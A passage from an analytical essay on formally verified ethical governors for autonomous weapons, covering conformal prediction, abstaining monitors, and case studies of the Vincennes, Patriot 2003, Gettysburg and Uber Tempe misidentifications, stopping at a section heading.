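Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, limits ε directly. The classifier returns the set of labels it can't rule out instead of a single label, and the governor allows an attack only if "civilian" is not in the set.

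To set this up for a 1% error rate, engineers could take 999 images of civilians that they didn't use in training. For each image, they calculate a score of 1 minus the confidence value for "civilian", so a high score means the classifier did badly. They sort the scores and take the 990th smallest, because 99% of (999 + 1) is 990. If that score is 0.97, the system includes "civilian" in the set whenever the confidence value for that label is at least 0.03. For a new image of a civilian from the same source, the chance that the set leaves out "civilian" is then at most 1%.

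The method doesn't need calibrated confidence values or any knowledge of the network's internals, but the new case must be exchangeable with the 999 test cases, meaning that every order of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. If the engineers photographed office workers in summer and the weapon is used around farmers in winter, the guarantee no longer applies.

Even without such a change, the 1% is an average over all civilians. If one civilian in 100 is a farmer with a rifle, the classifier could leave "civilian" out of the set for every such farmer and still meet the guarantee. Engineers could calibrate the classifier separately for armed civilians, but an error limit of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999 images per group. With fewer, the method has to include "civilian" in every set, so the weapon never fires.

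### Monitors that abstain

A monitor checks each input while the system runs and rejects those that the network is likely to get wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues built one for TaxiNet from patterns in the network's internal values that tend to accompany large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after too many failures in a row it aborts. Other possible checks include a confidence threshold and a test of whether a small change to the image would alter the label.

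The monitor accepted 82.1% of the images, and heading accuracy rose from 70% on all images to 76% on the accepted ones. The network got the heading wrong in 3,333 images, and the monitor rejected 1,143 of those, or about a third. It also rejected 840 images in which the heading was correct. The monitor makes the aircraft safer in the model, but the probability calculation still depends on the same assumptions.

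The model probably underestimates how often the drone would abort, because it assumes that every new image has the same 17.9% chance of failing. Under that assumption, ten failures in a row have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. But if the lens has fogged up, the next image will fail for the same reason as the last. Aborting would be the right response to a fogged lens, but a commander who relied on the model would be surprised by how often the drone aborted.

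Some monitors detect unfamiliar inputs, for example by measuring how far the network's internal values for an image are from its values for the training images, and abstaining above a set distance. Engineers can choose that distance so that the monitor rejects only about 5% of familiar images, as long as those images keep coming from the same source. They can't similarly limit the share of unfamiliar images it misses, because they have no representative sample of things they didn't expect. The monitor may also accept the farmer with the rifle, since he looks much like the armed men in the training set.

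Abstaining protects people only if the governor treats it as "unknown" and holds fire, not as missing information that counts as false.

### Whether a conditional proof is worth having

Defenders of verified governors can reply that a conditional guarantee narrows the search for faults. If the governor has a proof and the weapon kills a civilian, investigators can skip the rule checker and look at perception. Fisher, Dennis and Webster make a similar point when they distinguish a system that knowingly chose a dangerous action from one that had false beliefs. They also argue that this distinction helps regulators, who have to assume that a human pilot means well but can examine an autonomous system's choices in detail.

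Verification also finds mistakes. In a satellite program, a failed proof led Fisher and colleagues to bugs, including one that could make the satellite try to move to two places at once. Ordinary tests might easily have missed this bug because it took an unlucky combination of messages and plans to trigger it. They also report that the method can reveal inconsistencies in the Rules of the Air. These results are well worth the time, since each check takes less than half a minute.

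But the proof rules out only one component as the cause of a failure. In the unmanned aircraft, a bad landing could still come from a sensor, the step that turns its reading into a belief, the planner's description of the road, the ranking of concerns or the flight controls. A weapon's rules may also lack a term for the situation, such as "surrendering", and the model checker explores only the inputs that the program can receive.

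Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, propose a design in which separate modules each supply evidence about one ethical feature, such as safety or privacy, and a central arbiter makes the decision. Engineers could verify the arbiter on its own, and if each module kept a log, investigators could see which one had supplied a false statement. Dennis and Fisher also note that case studies in this field, including their own, gather evidence in very simple ways or receive the right information from outside. They call this part of the problem "particularly under-explored".

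How much the proof reduces harm depends on where the errors come from. If wrong labels caused 90 of 100 wrongful strikes and the rule checker caused 10, proving the rule checker correct could prevent at most those 10. An honest mistake also does not excuse an attacker who should have noticed a surrender.

The proof is still worth having if the army also gets a separate estimate of ε for the place where it will use the weapon. The army should also describe the result carefully. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* claims that "we can be certain the agent will always make the most ethical choices". The follow-up journal article, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), more accurately claims that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

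## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew believed the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship had no ethical governor, and the captain, Will Rogers, turned the firing key himself. But his decision went through the same steps as a governor's, from sensor data to a label, a rule check and an action, and the ship's computers recorded much of the process.

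Rear Admiral William Fogarty's report for the US military, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), compared those recordings with the crew's testimony. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, held its own inquiry. Iran's *Memorial* (1990), a pleading in its case against the United States at the International Court of Justice, objects that ICAO took much of its information from Fogarty and could not check most of it. This is a fair objection to using ICAO's report as independent evidence of what happened inside the ship, but it has less bearing on ICAO's findings about the airliner's radios and route.

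### The last seven minutes

The *Vincennes* was already in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when the airliner took off. One of its guns jammed, and the ship turned at 30 knots to keep another gun on the boats, so sharply that books and loose equipment fell from the consoles. The crew had reasons to expect an air attack. An Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked another American ship, the *Stark*, the year before. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by military and civilian aircraft, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble around the 4 July holiday.

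Fogarty's timeline runs as follows, in Iranian time, with distances in nautical miles from the ship:

| Time | Distance | Recorded altitude | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | Just after takeoff | Radar detected the aircraft, and an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 feet | An operator reported a military transponder code and a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 feet | The ship told its headquarters that it intended to fire at 20 miles |
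| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 feet | Rogers held fire |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 feet | Rogers heard that the aircraft was descending, and decided to fire |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 feet | The first missile left the ship |

The missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he became aware of the aircraft as a possible threat.

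The recordings contradict the crew on almost every point that made the aircraft look dangerous:

| | What Aegis, the ship's combat system, recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 12,950 feet at launch | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | 445 knots |
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
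| Position | Inside the airway, about three miles from its centreline | Off its route and moving to attack |

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, soon repeated the crew's errors to the public. He at first described the plane as diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

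Fogarty traced one operator's memory of 7,800 feet to a real reading from 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the airliner was falling towards the sea. That reading may explain the figure in the ship's report that evening, but it does not explain why operators called out a descent before the launch.

### A military reply attached to an airliner

In identification friend or foe (IFF), a ship sends a coded radio query and the aircraft's transponder answers with a number. Mode II is for military aircraft only, but both civilian and military aircraft can answer in Mode III. From takeoff until the missile hit, Flight 655 answered in Mode III with code 6760, as the control tower had instructed. Airbus had never delivered an airliner with Mode II equipment.

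The main Aegis computer matched each answer to a radar track, and it never recorded a Mode II answer for the airliner. But the identification supervisor had a separate display, which showed answers from a small area around a point he had selected. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the area did not move with it, and he did not change the setting for almost 90 seconds. At 300 knots, an aircraft covers about seven and a half nautical miles in that time.

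A military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas may then have answered the ship's query. Atmospheric conditions that morning trapped radio waves near the sea, which let them travel unusually far, an effect called ducting. The supervisor saw a Mode II answer with the code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced a possible F-14. Investigators couldn't confirm where the signal came from, but General George Crist, who reviewed the report as head of US Central Command, called the parked aircraft a plausible source.

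If this explanation is right, the transponder reading was genuine and the crew may have been right about what the code meant, but they attributed the reading to the wrong aircraft. A more accurate receiver would not have prevented this mistake.

Another operator, the tactical information coordinator, queried the airliner again after the announcement and received only a Mode III answer. This should have cast doubt on the only direct evidence that the aircraft was an F-14, though it didn't prove that the aircraft was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III. The F-14 label stayed on the ship's large display, and the coordinator became convinced that it was correct.

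### The reused track number

The combat system gave each radar contact a track number. The *Vincennes* first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, but the number soon changed to 4131. By 10:22, number 4474 belonged to a different aircraft, 110 miles away, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. An operator selected 4474 for five seconds at about that time. Someone at the same console had selected the number a few minutes earlier, when it still referred to the airliner, so the operator may have been looking for the airliner and read the other aircraft's data instead.

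Fogarty concluded that no track crossover occurred on the data link between the ships, because the link never gave track number 4131 to two aircraft at once. Someone could still have made the simpler mistake of typing the airliner's old track number.

Dotterway's (1992) Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, compared the recorded data statistically with what witnesses remembered. Her results support Rogers's argument that there was a problem with the track numbers and a second aircraft. She concluded that the crew's main failure was that they did not tell the two aircraft apart.

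The speeds in Fogarty's timeline give this theory some support. Two operators remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, which is much closer to the second aircraft's 448 knots than to the airliner's true speed. The altitude fits less well, since the second aircraft was at 11,900 feet and the crew reported 7,800 feet. The public timeline gives only one altitude for the second aircraft, so it doesn't show whether it was descending.

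### Warnings and silence

Rogers treated the pilot's failure to answer as a sign of danger. UPI (1988) quoted ICAO's finding that American ships sent seven challenges (Fogarty counted five) on 243 megahertz, a military distress frequency that the airliner had no equipment to receive. The ship's crew therefore could not tell from silence on that frequency who was flying the plane.

The ships also sent four challenges on 121.5 megahertz, the civilian distress frequency. Iran Air had instructed its pilots to monitor that frequency at all times over the Gulf. ICAO (1989) found that the crew were qualified and saw no sign that they were unfit to fly. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening because he was busy climbing and talking to air traffic control.

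Even a pilot who was listening might not have realised that the warnings were for him. The *Vincennes* addressed an "unknown aircraft" and gave a course, a speed and sometimes a position. According to ICAO findings in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*, only one request for identification was specific to Flight 655. In Fogarty's timeline, a nearby American frigate, the *Sides*, sent a challenge that gave the airliner's transponder code at 10:23, when Rogers had less than a minute left to decide. Fogarty recommended putting the code in every warning, which seems an easy improvement because pilots know their own code.

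The crew of the *Vincennes* also couldn't hear the airliner's pilot talking to air traffic controllers. According to Iran's pleading, the pilot sent his last routine radio message 11 seconds before the launch.

### How the label permitted the attack

The public version of Fogarty's report leaves out most of the rules of engagement, but it states that a captain's main responsibility was to defend his ship against an attack or an imminent threat of one. After the attack on the *Stark*, the US military also made clear that captains didn't have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

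The crew took many of the steps that should have protected an airliner. They queried the aircraft's transponder, sent warnings and asked headquarters for agreement. The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable, which listed Flight 655 for 09:50. The flight left 27 minutes late, but no other airliner was due to leave Bandar Abbas until 12:40. Iran points out that the airliner was still within its scheduled flight time, which ended at 10:45. An aircraft in the airway to Dubai at that hour was therefore a good candidate to be the late flight.

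One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. Rogers also let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. The commander at headquarters agreed to the attack as long as the ship warned the aircraft first. But he had no live data to check the report of an F-14, so he relied on the same misidentification.

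Fogarty found that the attack was within the rules of engagement "based upon the information presented to Captain Rogers". This finding does not establish whether the information was correct, and the proof of a verified governor has the same limitation.

In his endorsement of the Fogarty report, Crowe argued that the F-14 label made little difference, because without it the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe is right, the default label was at least as dangerous as the misattached transponder code. The default label also reverses the legal presumption of civilian status.

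Crowe probably underestimates the effect of the F-14 label, though. It was one of the reasons headquarters gave for agreeing to the attack, and it made the later reports of a descent easier to believe. The captain of the *Sides* judged the same aircraft harmless, partly because F-14s had limited ability to attack ships and partly because this aircraft was emitting no radar signals. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gun battle.

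### Scenario fulfilment and its critics

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the crew's memories differed so much from the recordings. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who expects an event unconsciously distorts new information to fit the expectation. On this account, the tactical information coordinator perceived a descent because he was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking aircraft would descend.

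The coordinator thought the officer running the ship's air defence team was inexperienced, so he decided to keep everyone informed himself. He repeated his reports whenever the internal radio circuit was free, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. Rogers's main adviser on air threats passed the reports on without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. The adviser later said he "had no reason to doubt them".

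This plausibly explains why nobody corrected the mistake, but it is less convincing about how the mistake began. The medical team arrived after the formal hearing had closed and had to explain an error whose outcome everyone knew. Fogarty also suggests, more simply, that the coordinator may have confused altitude with distance on his display, or may have called out only the distance, which others mistook for altitude. As an aircraft closes from 15 miles to nine, its distances sound much like falling altitudes in thousands of feet.

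Three other crew members believed the aircraft was descending. Crowe noted that they may not have reached this conclusion independently. Dotterway argues that stress mattered less than Fogarty thought, and her theory of a second aircraft could explain some of the wrong numbers. The two accounts are compatible, because someone who expected an attack would be less likely to question another aircraft's data.

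Iran argued that the American ships had not misidentified the airliner. But in a 1989 resolution, included in *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992), the ICAO Council called the destruction accidental and referred to "errors in identification of the aircraft".

### Whether automation would have saved the airliner

Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported, based on leaks, that investigators blamed the operators, not Aegis. Much of the sensor data was right. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on his ship's computer system, he "might not have engaged". A simple program, unaffected by the noise in the combat centre, could have compared successive altitudes and reported that the aircraft was climbing.

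The large display in front of Rogers could show the label "F-14" but not the aircraft's current altitude. Fogarty recommended adding an altitude option to the display and studying whether the IFF display could automatically follow a selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the large display to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, but disciplined nobody.

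The case for automating the decision to fire is much weaker. If a program had made the same mistaken association, attaching the Mode II answer to track 4131, and had set "enemy fighter" to true, the proportionality check in Arkin's governor would not have counted the 290 people aboard as civilians. The same problem arises in the example of the aid trucks. The correct altitude would have helped only if a rule forbade firing at a climbing aircraft, and Crowe argued that an aircraft at that height and distance could still have attacked the ship. Human supervision of an automated engagement mode, as with Patriot missiles in 2003, protects an aircraft only if the supervisors can notice the wrong label in time.

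Even without the misattached code, the recordings didn't prove that the aircraft was an airliner. Iranian military aircraft sometimes followed civilian airways and answered in Mode III. The best label was therefore "unknown", and the outcome would have depended on whether the rules treated that label as a reason to wait or to fire.

Fogarty considered visual identification the only sure way to distinguish an airliner from an attacker, but the Navy had too few aircraft in the region to provide it continuously. He proposed telling Iran that American forces would presume aircraft harmless only if they crossed the Gulf above 25,000 feet. This would have replaced a difficult judgment with an easy measurement. But Flight 655, whose assigned altitude was 14,000 feet, would still have been under suspicion unless Iran Air rerouted it to climb over land first. Crist rejected the proposed message because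 ICAO was already handling the matter.

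## Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft, 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that finds aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down with its own missiles. Its computer also labels what the radar finds, whereas on the *Vincennes* the crew applied the label that led to the shootdown. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. In a third incident, a US fighter attacked a Patriot radar.

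Patriot did well against its intended targets. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Eight of these engagements were clear successes and one was a probable success. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, counts 11 engagements in total, including the two that destroyed friendly aircraft.

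Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition missions, or roughly one for every 20,000 flights. Those two made up 18% of its 11 engagements. The share was this high despite the low rate per flight because real targets were even rarer than in the earlier example of the town, with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

### How a Tornado came to match a missile

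The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait shortly before three in the morning and had just begun to descend, at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was heading straight for the battery. Such missiles home in on radar signals, so a battery with its radar on is an obvious target. The crew sent an IFF query, received no answer and fired. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF Board of Inquiry.

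Patriot classified radar contacts mainly by their flight profile, meaning how they moved. The criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they had to cover the many models available worldwide. Under such broad rules, a fast jet coming down to land can closely resemble a missile diving at a radar. The Tornado met the criteria when it began its descent.

Broad criteria cause this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that some anti-radiation missiles dive at 400 knots and others at 1,200. A rule meant to catch every model must set its minimum speed at 400 knots, and most jets coming in to land also meet it. If the enemy has only the faster model, the minimum can be 1,000 knots, which excludes those jets.

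The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. This seems right, though it makes the classifier depend on intelligence about the enemy's weapons. If Iraq had secretly bought a slower missile, a tighter rule would have missed it.

### Why IFF did not correct the label

Coalition aircraft could answer an encrypted query in Mode 4 and an unencrypted one in Mode 1. The battery had working Mode 4 equipment, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure.

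The Tornado's crew didn't know that its IFF had failed. Ground staff had tested Mode 4 before engine start, the navigator had checked the switches at the right times, and the cockpit might not display some kinds of power failure. Procedures existed for flying home without IFF, but a crew could follow them only if it knew the equipment had failed. The Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had responded to any IFF query during the mission.

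The Board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor. Having the codes would generally make such an accident less likely, but if a power failure had shut down the whole transponder, Mode 1 would not have worked as a backup because it would have failed too.

An IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. Patriot's criteria still counted the lack of a reply as evidence that an aircraft was a missile. Missing information therefore helped to justify an attack, whereas in the example of the unrecognised cemetery it only failed to block one.

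The more often friendly aircraft fail to answer, the less silence should count as evidence of a missile. If missiles never answer, silence multiplies the odds of a missile by 100 when one friendly aircraft in 100 fails to answer, but by only five when one in five fails. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in Iraq and had done so in many training exercises. Its members were puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The people who set Patriot's criteria therefore had reason, years before the war, to treat silence as weak evidence.

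### What the battery could not see

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, so they had no wider picture of the aircraft in the area. In its summary, the Ministry of Defence judged that with this picture the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

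Better equipment at this one site would have solved only part of the problem. The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis ships didn't have the links and software to share their data and match up their tracks, though military planners tend to assume that they do. A battery on the battlefield could therefore be "very much alone".

The people who wrote the return procedures at Ali Al Salem hadn't accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries either. The Tornado followed the published heights and speeds. Even with the same classifier, a different route might have kept it from matching the criteria.

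### A rule applied correctly to a wrong label

The crew followed a rule that can be written as "for every *x*, if IncomingAntiRadiationMissile(*x*), then the battery may engage *x* in self-defence." The computer set the predicate to true for the Tornado, so the rule permitted the battery to engage it. A formally verified governor with the same rule and the same label would also have permitted the launch. Adding a ban on shooting at friendly aircraft would not have changed this, because the system had no label that identified the Tornado as friendly.

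The official findings also distinguish the rules the crew followed from how it classified the aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew believed it was defending itself and had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery misidentified the aircraft while following its self-defence rules.

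Central Command's officials blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder. The British Board listed Patriot's classification criteria first among the contributory factors. The Board's emphasis seems better, because some transponders will always fail, and a system that can mistake an aircraft with a failed transponder for an enemy missile will eventually do it again.

The Board also criticised the rules of engagement, which it thought were not robust enough to stop a crew from engaging a misclassified friendly aircraft. The fault began in classification, since the rule would have given the right answer if the label had been correct. But rule-writers can also decide how much evidence to require. Requiring a second source, or a few more seconds on the same course, might have saved the Tornado despite the wrong label.

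### The missile that wasn't there

Patriot needs an operator's approval for each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by leaving batteries in automatic mode but putting their launchers on standby. The system then couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which was meant to allow a second look.

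On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* from central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile, and the air defence command centre accepted the report. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was the missile's target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's conclusion that these reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

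Hawley writes that there was no missile, and that investigators later traced the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The officer in charge at the command centre wanted to prepare to fire and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. As the interceptor neared the predicted position, it switched on its seeker to look for a ballistic missile and detected the F/A-18.

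The Washington Post reported that, in Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, so the accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley was not there, but his version is more convincing because he explains how the shot happened, which the summary did not, and because he led the Army's later work on operator vigilance. Another press account, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, reports that soldiers also violated standard launch procedures, so the Tornado is a clearer case of a correct rule applied to a wrong label.

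If Hawley is right, the second look made things worse because it gave an ordinary order to get ready the same effect as an order to fire, and the officer either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure.

The two batteries' agreement may also have added very little evidence. If one report multiplied the odds of a real missile by 20, two independent reports would multiply them by 400. But if the same interference produced both reports, the second would add almost nothing.

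False tracks were probably more common than the shootdowns suggest. In the AI Incident Database, a witness named Riggs describes Patriot screens that labelled friendly aircraft as ballistic missiles and sometimes displayed missiles where there was no object. At one command post, a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in shouting at the crew not to shoot.

The third incident also began with a tracking error. A Patriot mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which bombed the radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The fighter's crew correctly recognized that a radar was tracking them but took the battery for an enemy one, much as the crew of the *Vincennes* may have attributed a real transponder code to the wrong aircraft.

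### One minute to decide

The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reported that the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before. The Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms.

An operator who sees only the computer's label can't tell a true alarm from a false one. If such an operator had had to approve or veto each of Patriot's 11 engagements and had vetoed half of them at random, this would on average have saved one friendly aircraft and let four or five ballistic missiles through. An operator with no other information would do better to approve every engagement, in which case requiring approval only adds delay.

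To check the computer's label, an operator needs evidence that would look different if the label were wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very little. Its link to headquarters was weak. It queried the aircraft's IFF and got no reply, but the computer had already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria, so the crew was counting the same evidence twice.

The British Board thought that if the crew had held fire, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed. So a human check can help when the situation becomes clearer within the time available. But a crew that waits to be sure may be killed if the target is a real anti-radiation missile, and this crew had no way to know whether it was.

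Boredom makes the task harder, and the general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very poor at watching an automated system for long periods and then stepping in at the right moment, and that an automated weapon with an undertrained crew is in practice fully automatic. An Army board thought the officer in the F/A-18 case had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley attributes the board's judgment to hindsight bias, and Central Command eventually decided against any punishment.

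The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control. It reasoned that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, whereas operators in the Iraq war had to pick out a few missiles among thousands of friendly aircraft. Hawley agrees that the procedures were a bad match for those conditions, but doubts that closer supervision can ever be reliable. The Board's proposals to fix Mode 4 and connect air defence systems to each other look more valuable than extra control alone, since they would give operators better information for their decisions.

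### Remedies and how well they worked

In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and the Tornado's cockpit warning to come on for every kind of IFF failure. The crew hadn't known that its transponder was silent, and both measures address that problem. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

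The US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from its own controllers. This prevented false positives largely by taking the weapon out of use. No Patriot fired again during that phase of the war, but Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles either, so this is poor evidence that the restriction was a good remedy. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands.

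The Army later added another layer of oversight to engagement decisions, trained operators on cases like those of 2003, and taught them to question the system's labels. Hawley thinks the most important change was accepting that the system can be wrong. But he wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that soldiers moved on before they became proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, he wrote, especially when events departed from the script, which is when a human check matters most.

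### Later shootdowns

In December 2024, during an attack by Houthi forces from Yemen, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One missile hit the first jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other missile passed within one or two plane lengths of the second jet. The ship had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

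The *Gettysburg*'s failures resemble those of 2003, when the Tornado's crew didn't know that the transponder that should have answered IFF queries was faulty. On the cruiser, the fault was in the equipment that should have read the answer. Its IFF and its data link, Link 16, had been unreliable for weeks, and the sailors on watch didn't know that IFF wasn't working. In both cases the shooter treated the lack of a reply as evidence about the aircraft's identity. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the cruiser's crew also believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and had tagged the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly".

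Navy investigators judged the captain more harshly than Central Command had judged the Patriot crews. They concluded that his decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him. The difference is fair because a warship defending a carrier had more ways to find out where its own aircraft were than an isolated battery did. The pilots also provided independent evidence when someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The officer overseeing the battle still did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

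The short summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to poor joint training, too little questioning by the crew and weak cohesion, but omits the IFF failure. One officer told TWZ and other reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident. More joint training would not have fixed the software, though a better-trained crew might have noticed it was failing.

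In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15Es during the American campaign against Iran. All six crew members survived. Central Command called the shootdowns a mistake made during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones (Ryan, *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*). Figures from the Congressional Research Service also list the three jets as friendly-fire losses (Valduga, 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*). In its first statement, Central Command said the cause was under investigation, so the statement doesn't establish whether a wrong label, a missing IFF reply or a mistaken order led to the shots.

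## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, logged the objects its software detected, the label it assigned to each and the path it predicted for each. The log makes it possible to trace the misclassification almost from one tenth of a second to the next, which nobody could do for the Patriot shootdowns.

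The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash from this log. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) also examines the car's brakes, the person in the driver's seat and Uber's management, and finds fault with all but the brakes.

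### Nine entries in the log

The SUV was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane. Herzberg was crossing from the central median, on the car's left, where there was no crosswalk. The car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Its software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | In the SUV's path? |
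|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above | No |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving | No |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Yes |

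The software never labelled her a pedestrian. (One sentence in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, gives the first label as "other", but its own table and the final report both give "vehicle".)

The sensors themselves did fairly well, detecting her from about 350 feet away at night, and the log recorded no sensor faults. She becomes visible on the forward camera's video only about two seconds before the impact, so radar and lidar gave the software more than three extra seconds.

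### How the labels produced a wrong prediction

Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its past positions and treated it as new. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software then usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. The changes in Herzberg's label would have mattered less if the software had kept her past positions.

Extending a straight line through the pedestrian's first few positions would have predicted the collision. When the radar first detected her, she was about 10 feet from the median, and the SUV's lane began about 23 feet ahead of her. At a walking pace of 5 feet per second, she would reach that lane in under five seconds, and the SUV was 5.6 seconds away.

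Sometimes a label lasted long enough for the software to measure movement, and the prediction was still wrong. The software assigned each type of object a typical goal, and for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal was to travel along the lane. So at 3.9 seconds and again at 2.5 seconds before impact, it predicted that the pedestrian would continue up the left lane beside the SUV, when she was walking across it. Keeping the label "vehicle" throughout might not have saved her.

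The correct label would have helped, but less than it should have, because the software did not give pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict a crossing from their measured movement, but only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians. The missing goal and the tracker's loss of movement history therefore made each other worse, because the software could recognise a person crossing in an unexpected place only from the history that the tracker kept deleting.

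Jaywalking was foreseeable, but Uber left it out of the software's list of goals. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber had trained them for this with dummies that moved into the road.

### Why "yield to pedestrians" never applied

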